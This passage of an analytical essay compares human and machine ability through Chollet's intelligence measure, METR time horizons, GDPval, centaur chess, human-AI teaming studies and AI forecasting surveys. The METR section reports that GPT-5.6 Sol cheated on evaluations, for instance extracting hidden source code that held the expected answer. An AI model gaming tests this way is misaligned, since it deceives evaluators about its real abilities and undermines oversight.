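and its intelligence is the average over the tasks in the range. The top line measures how much the task requires the system to cope with situations that its knowledge and practice did not cover. Suppose two robots learn to mend a new kind of lock equally well, one after 10 practice locks and the other after 1,000. If both began with knowledge worth another 10 practice locks, the quick learner scores about 50 times as much (1,010/20), although a customer with a broken lock would notice no difference.

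From the customer's point of view, one could reply to Chollet that only performance counts for practical purposes. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues made a similar reply in a 2026 comment in Nature. In a passage reproduced in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they write that a player who took ten years to master chess is just as good at it as one who took a year.

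This is true of chess, and Chollet accepts that performance is the right measure when we want only the task as originally specified. But if both masters had to learn bridge, we would expect more from the one who learned chess in a year. Even a landlord who cares only about performance should care how well his robot learns if he keeps it for ten years, because the building will get new boilers, locks and tenants in that time. He can measure performance over the ten years and include the time and cost of retraining. His measure comes closer to Chollet's the more the job changes.

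On the amount of experience, people are still far ahead. Children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while language models train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many, as Margondai and colleagues report. Larger models learn more from each example, which might seem to offer a way to close the gap, but *the sample efficiency black hole*, an essay of June 2026, points out a limit. In the usual formula, a model's error is

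*E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model, *D* is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. Making the model infinitely large removes the middle term but leaves the last one untouched. With the constants from DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study, an infinitely large model would need about 12 per cent as much data as one of the most economical size to reach the same error. That saves a factor of about nine, when the gap is at least a thousand. Better training methods could change the formula, but size alone would not be enough.

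Chollet's measure is hard to apply because it requires a figure for prior knowledge, and it is unclear how much evolution built into a child's brain. His 2019 view that current AI could handle only slight variations on its training also looks dated. It is hard to square with GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7 per cent on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, a descendant of a test in his paper. But the score does not account for the data Astra trained on before it saw the games, so it doesn't show that Astra learns as efficiently as a person.

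### Twenty steps in a row

Skill at separate tasks may also fail to add up to skill at a longer job. If a job has *n* steps that each succeed independently with probability *p*, and any failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing it is *p*^*n*.

| Success at each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

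A machine that gets 95 per cent on a test of single steps may fail at most jobs that need twenty of them, because the chances of success at each step multiply. But the same arithmetic applies to people. If a caretaker succeeds at 95 per cent of steps and a robot at 97, the robot will finish 54 per cent of twenty-step jobs and the caretaker only 36. The arithmetic alone is no reason to think that a machine better at every step will be worse at the whole job.

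The difference comes from catching mistakes. Suppose the caretaker notices nine out of ten of his mistakes and redoes those steps, while the robot notices none. The caretaker then gets each step right 99.5 per cent of the time and finishes 90 per cent of twenty-step jobs. The robot would still score higher on every step in a test that counted only first attempts, but the caretaker would be far more likely to finish the job.

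The product rule underestimates the chance of finishing a job when someone can catch an error and undo it before it does damage. A programmer can run the code, read the error message and try again, but a plumber can't undo a cut in the wrong pipe, and a clerk can't take back an email sent to the wrong tenant. The rule also underestimates that chance when failures come together. If a robot's only fault is a camera that doesn't work on one day in twenty, it succeeds at 95 per cent of steps and also finishes 95 per cent of jobs that fit into a day.

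Sometimes the rule is too lenient, because one mistake makes the next more likely. Margondai and colleagues describe Vending-Bench, a 2025 test in which AI models ran a simple simulated business for a long time. In some runs, every model got into a loop of failures and never recovered. These failures had no clear connection with how much text the model could take in at once, so running out of memory doesn't seem to explain them.

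### METR's time horizons

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50 per cent time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs each model on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. METR reads the horizon off this curve, and a stricter version uses an 80 per cent success rate. The 50 per cent horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019, and later estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

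The length of task a model can handle depends heavily on the reliability required. In METR's original measurement, GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of only about 25 minutes. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model in which every minute of a task carries the same risk of a mistake that makes the whole task fail. Under that assumption, the 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of the 50 per cent one, and the 99 per cent horizon about a seventieth. A model with an even chance of completing a 12-hour task would then be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of up to about ten minutes.

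GPT-5's horizon fell to less than a third, from 137 minutes to 25, probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR found that among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore help with only some of its failures. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

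By 2026 the tasks were almost too easy to measure the best models. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon at 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). A test needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, and Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, and METR considered its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

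GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated cheating. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test or uses forbidden methods. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR didn't regard any of the estimates as a reliable measure of Sol's ability. In November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer and more open-ended tasks, which should raise the old 16-hour ceiling.

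A time horizon also doesn't compare a model's success rate with people's. METR bases its human times on successful attempts, so a model with a 12-hour horizon might succeed at 12-hour tasks more or less often than experts do. An earlier test of AI research tasks did compare AI agents with human experts under time limits. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts, but with 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents date from 2024, and much better ones now exist, but the result still shows that the winner can depend on the time allowed, even for the same kind of work.

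METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a professional's day of work. Its human testers have the relevant skills but lack an insider's knowledge of the project, and its tasks involve no colleagues or changing instructions. METR also does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do one each. It defines a long task as one where later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, such as fixing a complex program in which each repair reveals a new fault.

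### Single deliverables and whole projects

Two tests of paid work give very different impressions of AI. Each task in OpenAI's GDPval is to produce a single deliverable, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. In the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, each task is a complete freelance project that a client had already paid a person to do.

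| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations | 240 projects |
| Time a professional needs | 7 hours on average | 28.9 hours on average, median 11.5 |
| Condition for success | Experts who don't know who did the work rate it as good as a professional's or better | Reviewers judge that a reasonable client would accept the work |
| GPT-5's success rate | 38.8% | 1.7% |

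When the Remote Labor Index appeared, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects, or about six in 240. When OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025, the best model it tested matched or beat the professionals in just under half the tasks, and OpenAI has since reported 83 per cent for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. However, OpenAI is marking its own models on its own test, and Margondai and colleagues add that the expert graders agreed with one another only to a limited extent.

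The greater length of the projects explains only part of the gap. Suppose that GPT-5 succeeded on 38.8 per cent of seven-hour tasks and that its success rate fell with length as in Ord's model. Its success rate on an 11.5-hour project would then be about 21 per cent. Half of the freelance projects were shorter than that, so GPT-5 should have completed at least a tenth of all the projects, but it completed only 1.7 per cent.

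The rest of the gap must come from what the projects involved and how strictly reviewers judged them. Many required video, audio, animation or 3D design, which the models of 2025 handled worse than documents. Some agents delivered corrupted or incomplete files. Projects also often have several parts that must fit together, and some agents produced drawings that might each have passed on their own but that no client could build from, because the same house looked different from one view to the next.

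Neither test is a fair sample of work. GDPval over-represents office documents, which language models are good at, and the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects over-represent design and media, which they were bad at. GDPval is the more relevant test for a company deciding whether to let AI draft its reports. The Remote Labor Index is more relevant if the company wants to hand over a whole project without checking the result, although the scores from 2025 are too old to describe the models available now.

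### The argument that AGI has arrived

Chen and his co-authors, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, believe that AI already has human-level general intelligence. Their argument, which Johnson describes for the University of California, can be set out in five premises.

1. General intelligence is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, with strong performance across many domains.
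2. Individual humans have it.
3. It therefore can't require anything that individual humans lack, such as perfection or mastery of every subject. Nor does it require features that humans merely happen to have, such as a body.
4. We judge whether other people have it from their behaviour, and should judge machines in the same way.
5. Large language models behave as a generally intelligent person would.

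If all five are true, these models have general intelligence.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to the definition itself in the Daily Nous discussion. He argues that a large enough table listing a good reply to every possible conversation could do anything that people do through a keyboard, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table could never exist, because a vocabulary of 30,000 words allows about 10⁴⁴⁷ possible strings of 100 words, while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin answers that size doesn't matter to the conceptual point, and he is right that behaviour alone can't define intelligence if the table is even conceivable. But he also says language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce good answers without being so large. That assumes the models are unintelligent, which is what he and Chen's group disagree about.

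Few people deny that humans have general intelligence, though critics such as Goldfeder and colleagues think our abilities are too specialised to be called general. Since no person is perfect, it is also hard to argue that general intelligence requires perfection. Chen and colleagues apply this to *hallucinations*, the false statements that language models make with confidence, and point out that people also confidently assert false memories.

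A reader of Daily Nous replied that a philosophy professor can usually say which of her answers are likely to be wrong, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models typically reported 80 to 100 per cent confidence whether or not they were right. This is a better objection than the number of errors, because a system that can't detect when it may be wrong can't catch its mistakes, and will therefore do worse at long tasks than its success at single steps suggests. The weakness is one of degree, though, and newer models may judge their own answers better.

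Chen's group argues that intelligence doesn't require a body, citing Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech without being any less intelligent. Daniel Story, another commenter, noticed a tension between this and the group's definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all human cognitive tasks. If some of those tasks involve controlling movement, a mind without a body can't do them. The group can reply that controlling movement isn't a cognitive task, or that "almost all" allows for the exception, but then whether a bodiless mind counts as generally intelligent depends on which tasks they put on the list.

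Will Conner added that people who consider a body necessary usually mean that intelligence has to respond to feedback from its surroundings, which Hawking could do. Goldfeder and colleagues cite a test proposed by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to enter a strange kitchen and make coffee. A language model without arms would fail, but so would Hawking. A fairer test would give each of them a camera and a willing helper. If the model then couldn't guide the helper to the right cupboard or notice that the kettle was unplugged, its failure would be mental rather than physical.

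Maudlin argues that judging machines and people by the same behaviour ignores relevant evidence. We can usually recognise fruit in a shop at a glance, but we would look more closely if we knew that many people were making convincing imitations. Chollet's point about chess supports him, because the same performance is better evidence of general ability in a person than in a program built to play. Language models may still have general intelligence, but for these reasons they should have to pass more varied tests than a person would, including tests that their developers didn't know about in advance.

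Chen and his co-authors offer three tiers of evidence that models behave intelligently, and hold that the best models have reached the first two. The lowest tier is ordinary conversation. In one study, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they judged the actual humans to be. The next tier is expert performance, such as achieving gold-medal results at olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve.

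Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that good test results should not be confused with general intelligence. They note that an earlier chatbot, Eugene Goostman, fooled judges with conversational tricks. They also cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, even ones they hadn't seen before, though nobody would infer that pigeons reason flexibly. In a comparison of how people and language models rate news sources, the two often agreed, but people tended to withhold judgment when they had little evidence and the models did not.

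These examples show that different processes can produce the same result, but they don't show that only one of those processes can be intelligent. The news ratings are more damaging because they reveal a difference in behaviour that would matter to anyone who relied on them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen's group of weakening the original meaning of AGI, and appeal to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. But that definition scores an agent only by its success across environments, so it supports the case for wider tests, not for looking inside the machine.

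*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and his co-authors slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". AGI has acquired other meanings, including the economic one in OpenAI's charter, so someone could accept all five premises and still deny that AGI in OpenAI's sense exists.

The argument also wouldn't show that machines are superior to people, because individual humans already meet its standard, including people as different in ability as a porter and a Nobel laureate. Chen and his co-authors themselves distinguish general intelligence from superintelligence. They also leave the body out of their definition, so their argument doesn't address the physical half of the 1999 forecast.

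## Superiority as the point where people add nothing

By one definition, machines are superior to people in a domain when adding a human to the machine no longer improves the result. A hospital could test this for diagnosis by giving the same cases to a machine alone and to the machine working with a doctor, then comparing the number of correct diagnoses. This definition doesn't require a common scale for different abilities, so nobody would have to decide how much diagnosis matters compared with surgery.

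On the scale of relative ability, the point where people add nothing is called "efficient", one level above "superhuman". The Go program KataGo is superhuman but not efficient, because an amateur who knew that it handles rings of stones badly could improve its results by stepping in when a ring began to form.

Genewein and colleagues consider a general version, "human obsolescence", under which a superintelligence would be a system that does virtually as well alone as with a large group of humans. They prefer their expert-group standard, partly because obsolescence may be much harder to reach. Suppose a machine solves 95 out of 100 research problems, experts without it solve 60, and the experts and the machine together solve 97. The machine has beaten the experts but not made them obsolete, so the two standards measure different things.

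Their other reason is that the name can mislead people. Even if people could add no more thinking, somebody would still have to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile. A robot might design any garden better than a human gardener could, but the owner must still say whether she wants roses or vegetables. If her choice counts as a contribution, people will never be obsolete, so the definition works only if saying what is wanted counts as part of the task rather than as help with it.

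This definition of superiority also has to assume that the human and the machine work together in the best available way. A team can always match its better member by letting that member decide everything. If it does worse, the fault lies in how the two work together, and a better arrangement might show that both have something to add.

### Human-and-engine chess teams

Chess has the longest record of teams that combine people and computers. In June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in which he and his opponent could both consult a computer. From 2005, "freestyle" tournaments let entrants use any programs and helpers, so teams of people and chess engines, known as *centaurs*, played against engines alone.

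The 2006 event came close to a direct test. According to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, the engine Rybka finished second when playing with its author, Vasik Rajlich, and third when playing unassisted. For broader evidence, *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a later engine to judge about 850 performances by freestyle entrants from 2005 to 2008 and about as many by computers from the same years. The freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose the later engine's preferred move, but slightly less than their share of the top places for average error size, so even then their advantage depended on how one measured good play.

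By 2014 the teams' advantage over engines was small. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reported that after 18 of the tournament's 29 rounds, teams had won 24 games against engines, drawn 59 and lost 13. That is a score of 56 per cent, or a lead of about 40 Elo points. However, the teams had played White, which moves first, in 54 of the 96 games, and 20 of their 24 wins came with White. If they had played White in half the games and scored at the same rates, their score would have been about 54 per cent, and a lead that small over 96 games could be luck.

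One private engine, running on unusually powerful computers, tied with the teams at four wins each and 22 draws. The teams scored 58 per cent against the other engines. Extra processors may therefore have helped about as much as an extra person, and a fair test would have to give both sides the same hardware.

According to Nickel, people still decided how long to think, compared the output of different engines, and looked deeper into critical lines. They also lost time operating the software and sometimes entered the wrong move. In one game, a player trusted his engines' evaluation that the position was drawn and missed a winning attack. His opponent, who was running a different engine, saw the winning move on his own screen while he waited, so comparing engines could have won the game.

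In July of that year, the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky teamed up with the 2008 engine Rybka 3 to play the much newer Stockfish 5. As he describes in *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, he lost the first game. At least in that game, a strong human couldn't make up for six years of progress in engines. He would have had to play on Stockfish's side to find out whether he could add anything to it.

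In a 2017 tournament, the teams no longer led the engines. After about 20 rounds, the two leading engines had 11½ points from 20 games and three of the teams had 11, according to an unofficial recount that the forum user Ozymandias posted in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. About 85 to 90 per cent of these entrants' games were draws. An engine later won the tournament, but the scores suggest that engines and teams were about equal.

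People remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days to consider a move and may consult engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), the world champion Jon Edwards describes a 2017 game he won with a prepared move whose strength engines missed unless they searched deeply. Such wins became very rare once players had engines based on neural networks, and even one of the wins that brought Edwards his title was due to a clerical error.

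The next world championship final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws in 136 games. Tani (2025) explains in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that the other ten games were wins only because one player died. Ten players shared the title.

These draws don't prove that people add nothing. Every finalist was a person using engines, so no engine played alone. People may also still find slightly better moves, but engines may defend too well for those moves to win. The organisers of a leading engine championship avoid this problem by starting games from risky, unbalanced positions, according to The Spectator. A much better test would be to play matches from such positions between an engine and the same engine with a human partner.

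On this evidence, human help stopped making a visible difference sometime between 2014 and the early 2020s, and sooner in games of a few hours than in games that lasted for months. By this definition, machines became superior at chess about two decades after one beat the world champion.

Choosing between chess engines that disagree used to be the human's main job, but a program can now do it, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024). Researchers combined up to ten versions of a chess system with different strategies. The combination played better than the original system alone, so a second opinion was still useful even when it didn't come from a person.

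### Experiments on people working with AI

Few other activities have tournaments like these, but researchers have run many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual results vary) better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

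The average conceals two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding people made the result worse by 0.54. One team of researchers used the same experimental design for both of these tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

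In more than 95 per cent of the combinations in the analysis, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. In the hotel-review experiment, if the people and the AI made their mistakes independently, the AI would be right in about 69 per cent of disagreements. Somebody who couldn't tell when the AI was wrong should have accepted its answer every time, which would have raised the combined score from 69 to 73 per cent. The experiment shows that people overruled the AI too often, but they may still have had useful knowledge.

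These results describe the AI of several years ago. *AutoAnalysis*, published by the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in October 2026, covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of those results included a score for the AI alone, and in these, people with AI fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although the experiments may also have differed in other ways. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

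Combining people with AI therefore remains a problem with the newer models. But an average over hundreds of different tasks can't show whether people add nothing to a particular task. To find out, researchers would need to try several ways for people and AI to work together on that task and compare the best one with the AI alone. Both analyses also require a score for people alone, so they leave out tasks that people can do only with a machine's help.

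### The extra pair of hands

The definition has a different problem when the result is a quantity. If a robot moves 100 boxes an hour and a porter moves 5, together they move 105. The robot is twenty times as fast, but the porter still adds to the total, and always will as long as he can carry a box without getting in the way. Taken literally, the definition implies that no robot could be superior at moving boxes.

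A warehouse owner would instead ask whether she could move more boxes by spending the porter's wage on robots. This correction is sensible, but it makes superiority depend on prices.

AI Impacts distinguishes two meanings of "human-level". A machine is human-level *at any cost* if it can reproduce what a human does, however expensive or slow it is. It is human-level *at human cost* if it also costs no more than a human and can be used in the same situations. Suppose a cleaner earns £15 an hour and a robot that cleans equally well costs £1,500 an hour. The robot is human-level at any cost but not at human cost, so no hotel would replace its cleaners with it.

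Each meaning suits different questions. The hotel's cleaners need to know whether a machine can do their work for what a person costs, because that determines whether they will keep their jobs. Someone who wonders how the public would react to a humanlike machine, or whether it might be dangerous, can't ignore an expensive one, because even a single machine could matter a great deal.

The gap between the two may close quickly for software. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task to a quarter or less each year. At that rate, a program that cost a hundred times a human wage would match it in a little over three years. A robot also needs motors, batteries and repairs, which may not get cheaper as fast. Suppose the cleaning robot's hourly cost were £1,400 for computing and £100 for its body, and the body's cost stayed the same.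 After four years the computing would cost about £5 an hour, but the robot would still cost about £105, seven times the cleaner's wage.

### Reports and repairs

Even a machine that is better and cheaper at everything may leave useful work for people. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 10 reports or make 10 repairs, and a person can write 1 report or make 4 repairs. The machine has an *absolute advantage* at both, which means that it does more of either in the same time. But the machine gives up one report for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only a quarter of a report. The person therefore has a *comparative advantage* at repairs, which means that they give up less other work to make each one. The economist David Ricardo used this idea in 1817 to explain why countries gain from trade even if one of them produces everything more efficiently.

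If the office needs four repairs every hour and as many reports as it can get, it has these choices:

| Arrangement | Repairs | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| The machine does everything | 4 | 6 |
| The machine makes the repairs and both write reports | 4 | 7 |
| The person makes the repairs and the machine writes reports | 4 | 10 |

The person should make the repairs, even though the machine makes them two and a half times as fast, because this frees 24 minutes of machine time for four more reports. This is true only while machine time is scarce. If the office had a second, idle machine, that machine could make the repairs and the person would add nothing to the total the office needs.

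The scarcity of machine time also limits the wage. If an extra hour of machine time costs £50, the 24 minutes are worth £20, and the office gains by paying a person anything less. If it costs £5, they are worth £2. The person's comparative advantage is the same in both cases, but nobody can live on £2 an hour. Comparative advantage shows who should do which work, but it doesn't guarantee that the work will pay a living wage.

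A person can also add nothing because the office has no use for more reports. If it needs only six, the machine can finish everything by itself within the hour. Working with people may also take up machine time. If the machine has to spend half an hour checking the person's repairs, the office loses five reports to gain four.

Employment is poor evidence of whether machines are more capable than people. People may keep jobs that machines could do better in every respect, because the machines are being used for other work. They may also lose jobs to machines that are worse but very cheap. Forecasts that robots will surpass people and forecasts that robots will replace them therefore need separate criteria for judging whether they have come true.

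### Jurors, runners and visitors

People have an advantage in some activities just because they are human. The surveys of AI researchers include an instruction to ignore this advantage, and whether ignoring it is principled depends on the activity.

The exclusion is reasonable for juries. If the law allows only people to serve, the verdict of twelve machines is void, however well they weigh the evidence. Adding people would make the verdict valid, so machines could not be superior by the no-added-value definition. But a change in the law could reverse this without any change in the machines, and a forecast about what machines can do shouldn't depend on the law.

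The exclusion should cover only eligibility, though, because a juror also needs skills, such as noticing when a witness contradicts himself. One way to separate eligibility from skill is to imagine a robot and a human who do exactly the same thing. Any advantage the human still has comes from being human, and any other advantage comes from skill. A forecaster can ignore the preference of diners who want human waiters even when the service is identical, but not of diners who want them because robots spill the soup, since those robots are worse at the job.

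A robot that matched Sabastian Sawe's pace throughout the London Marathon would not have won, because the race is a competition between people. It would still have run as fast as he did, and that speed should count in a forecast about physical ability.

In care work, it is harder to separate skill from the value of being human. Lifting a patient safely and noticing that she is in pain are skills, so they belong in the comparison. A visit from her son matters because he is her son, and another human could not replace him either. Some cases fall between these. A patient may tell a nurse about her symptoms because she believes the nurse has felt pain too. A robot that said the same words might learn less and therefore treat her less well. A forecaster interested only in skill can exclude the nurse's advantage, but a hospital deciding whether to replace its nurses cannot, because the patient's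 health depends on it.

A forecaster who gives the nurse no credit for being human must also ignore any advantage a machine gets from not being human. For example, another patient might admit to a machine how much he drinks because no person is listening.

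## How forecasters have turned the comparison into questions

Asking forecasters when machines will surpass people requires defining what would count as surpassing them. Several groups have done this, and had to settle some of the choices that Moravec's prediction left open: which tasks count, which humans and machines to compare, how to combine the results, and what conditions and costs to specify. The forecast dates range from 2028 to 2098, partly because the groups made these choices differently.

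### Every task and every occupation

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when they expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks other researchers about *full automation of labour*, the point at which engineers could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. It tells both groups to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Neither question excludes physical work or specifies whether the human workers are average or the best.

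The table shows the year by which respondents, taken together, gave each event a 50 per cent chance.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2023 figures are from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). AI Impacts published the latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, so the respondents had not seen any of the models released since. These dates are from Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Portfolio also reports that only about 10 per cent of the people invited replied, and that researchers at the leading AI companies were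 probably under-represented.

The two columns are inconsistent. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do the same for every occupation. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, yet respondents have put it more than half a century later in every survey. The early dates in the 2023 survey conflict too, with respondents giving HLMI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2027 and full automation the same chance by 2037.

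An occupation requires somebody to combine its tasks, but "every task" already includes that work, because running a hospital ward for a week is itself a task.

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* points out that the two questions went to different people, so no respondent necessarily contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and in 2023, 1,714 people answered the first and 774 the second. Random groups of that size should hold similar views, so the 69-year gap must come mainly from differences between the questions.

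### Why the dates differ

Grace and colleagues did not know the cause, but they suggested four possibilities. First, only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This difference could explain the whole gap only if respondents thought disruption was quite likely. For example, if they would have given HLMI an 80 per cent chance by 2116 without disruption, they would have to put the chance of major disruption at 37.5 per cent or more to bring that down to 50 per cent.

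Another possibility is that respondents thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. The survey's list of tasks included folding laundry and wiring a new house, so tasks were clearly meant to include physical ones. The respondents' other answers also count against this explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, they had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were computing and mathematical jobs (91 people), followed by scientific ones (77). Of the five most common categories, only healthcare (56) involves much physical work. If clumsy robots had been the main reason for the late dates, more people would presumably have named plumbers or electricians.

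Respondents may also have given the date when they expected employers to adopt the machines, despite instructions in the question not to. The peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) mentions neither this explanation nor the one about physical work, but keeps the point about disruption and another about the order of the questions.

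The order of the questions seems the most promising explanation. People who gave a date for full automation had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then tried to think of the last job that would be automated. One exception is enough to delay "better at everything", so people who look for exceptions should give later dates. People asked about "every task" had no such prompt and may have imagined machines that were better at tasks in general. If so, 2047 is a forecast of something closer to "better at most things". AI Impacts could test this by asking half of the HLMI group which task machines will master last, and only then asking for a date.

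Grace explains in *FAQ* that the researchers tested the questions on people who talked aloud about what they thought each one meant. Even so, answers to the same question depend on its format. In 2023, people asked for the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability put the 50 per cent point 17 years away, while those asked for its probability by given years put it 34 years away. Grace recommends treating all the dates as rough estimates.

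The analysis also adds some uncertainty. Each person gives only three pairs of year and probability. The researchers fit a curve through each person's answers and then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. Small changes in data cleaning and code moved the 2022 survey's date for HLMI from 2059 to 2060, a far smaller effect than that of changing "tasks" to "occupations".

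Respondents also gave only a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, rising to 60 per cent within thirty years. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls this absurd, because a machine so unlike a person would not beat people at everything by only a small margin. He is probably right about most tasks, for the same reasons given for thinking that human-level machines would already be far ahead. But the question concerned *all* professions, and machines could be far ahead in most while only just overtaking people in the last one. The 10 per cent estimate is therefore consistent, though it may be too low.

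The question in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, is more specific. It requires machines collectively to do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The tasks come from O\*NET and include physical work. The 90 per cent threshold lets respondents ignore a single exception, and the question specifies which humans the machines must outperform, but it sets no limit on cost.

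### Metaculus and the model car

Metaculus, a website where people forecast the answers to precisely worded questions, has two popular questions about general AI. The easier one asks when the first "weakly general" system will arrive. To qualify, a single program must pass a text-only Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. It must also score 90 per cent on a test of common-sense reasoning, do better than three quarters of students on the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge in less than 100 hours of play. Metaculus (2023) describes these tasks as easy for a typical college-educated human.

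The harder question is when the first "general AI system" will be devised. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio, and the judges try to catch the machine out. It must also average 90 per cent on MMLU, with at least 75 per cent in every subject, and solve 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. Given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, it must also assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, specifies only that "at least some humans" can complete the tasks.

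In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was August 2028 for the easier question, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the harder one, from about 1,900. The car test probably accounts for only part of that 50-month gap, because the conversation, knowledge and programming tests also differ. The MMLU requirement could also cause a delay unrelated to ability. Gema and colleagues found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions they checked, so a system that knew virology perfectly might not reach 75 per cent in that subject.

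Some of the gap could also arise just from adding a condition. Suppose forecasters gave the car test an even chance of being passed by 2030, and the other three tests an even chance of all being passed by then. If the two were independent, the chance of meeting all the conditions by 2030 would be 25 per cent, so the median for the whole question would be later than for either part. Metaculus would need to run the harder question without the car test to find out how much the physical part matters.

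The car task is a very limited test, even of the body. It requires careful handling and following a diagram, but no strength, stamina or balance. In people, success at one physical task is weak evidence of success at others, and there is little reason to expect it to be stronger evidence in robots.

Both questions require one system to do everything, which rules out the chess engine, crane and car working separately. Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* also requires that somebody demonstrate the system or that its developers state credibly that it can meet the criteria. If people dispute this, the question's author and two AI experts he has chosen decide by majority vote. These rules make an answer likely, but a company's confident statement is weaker evidence than a demonstration.

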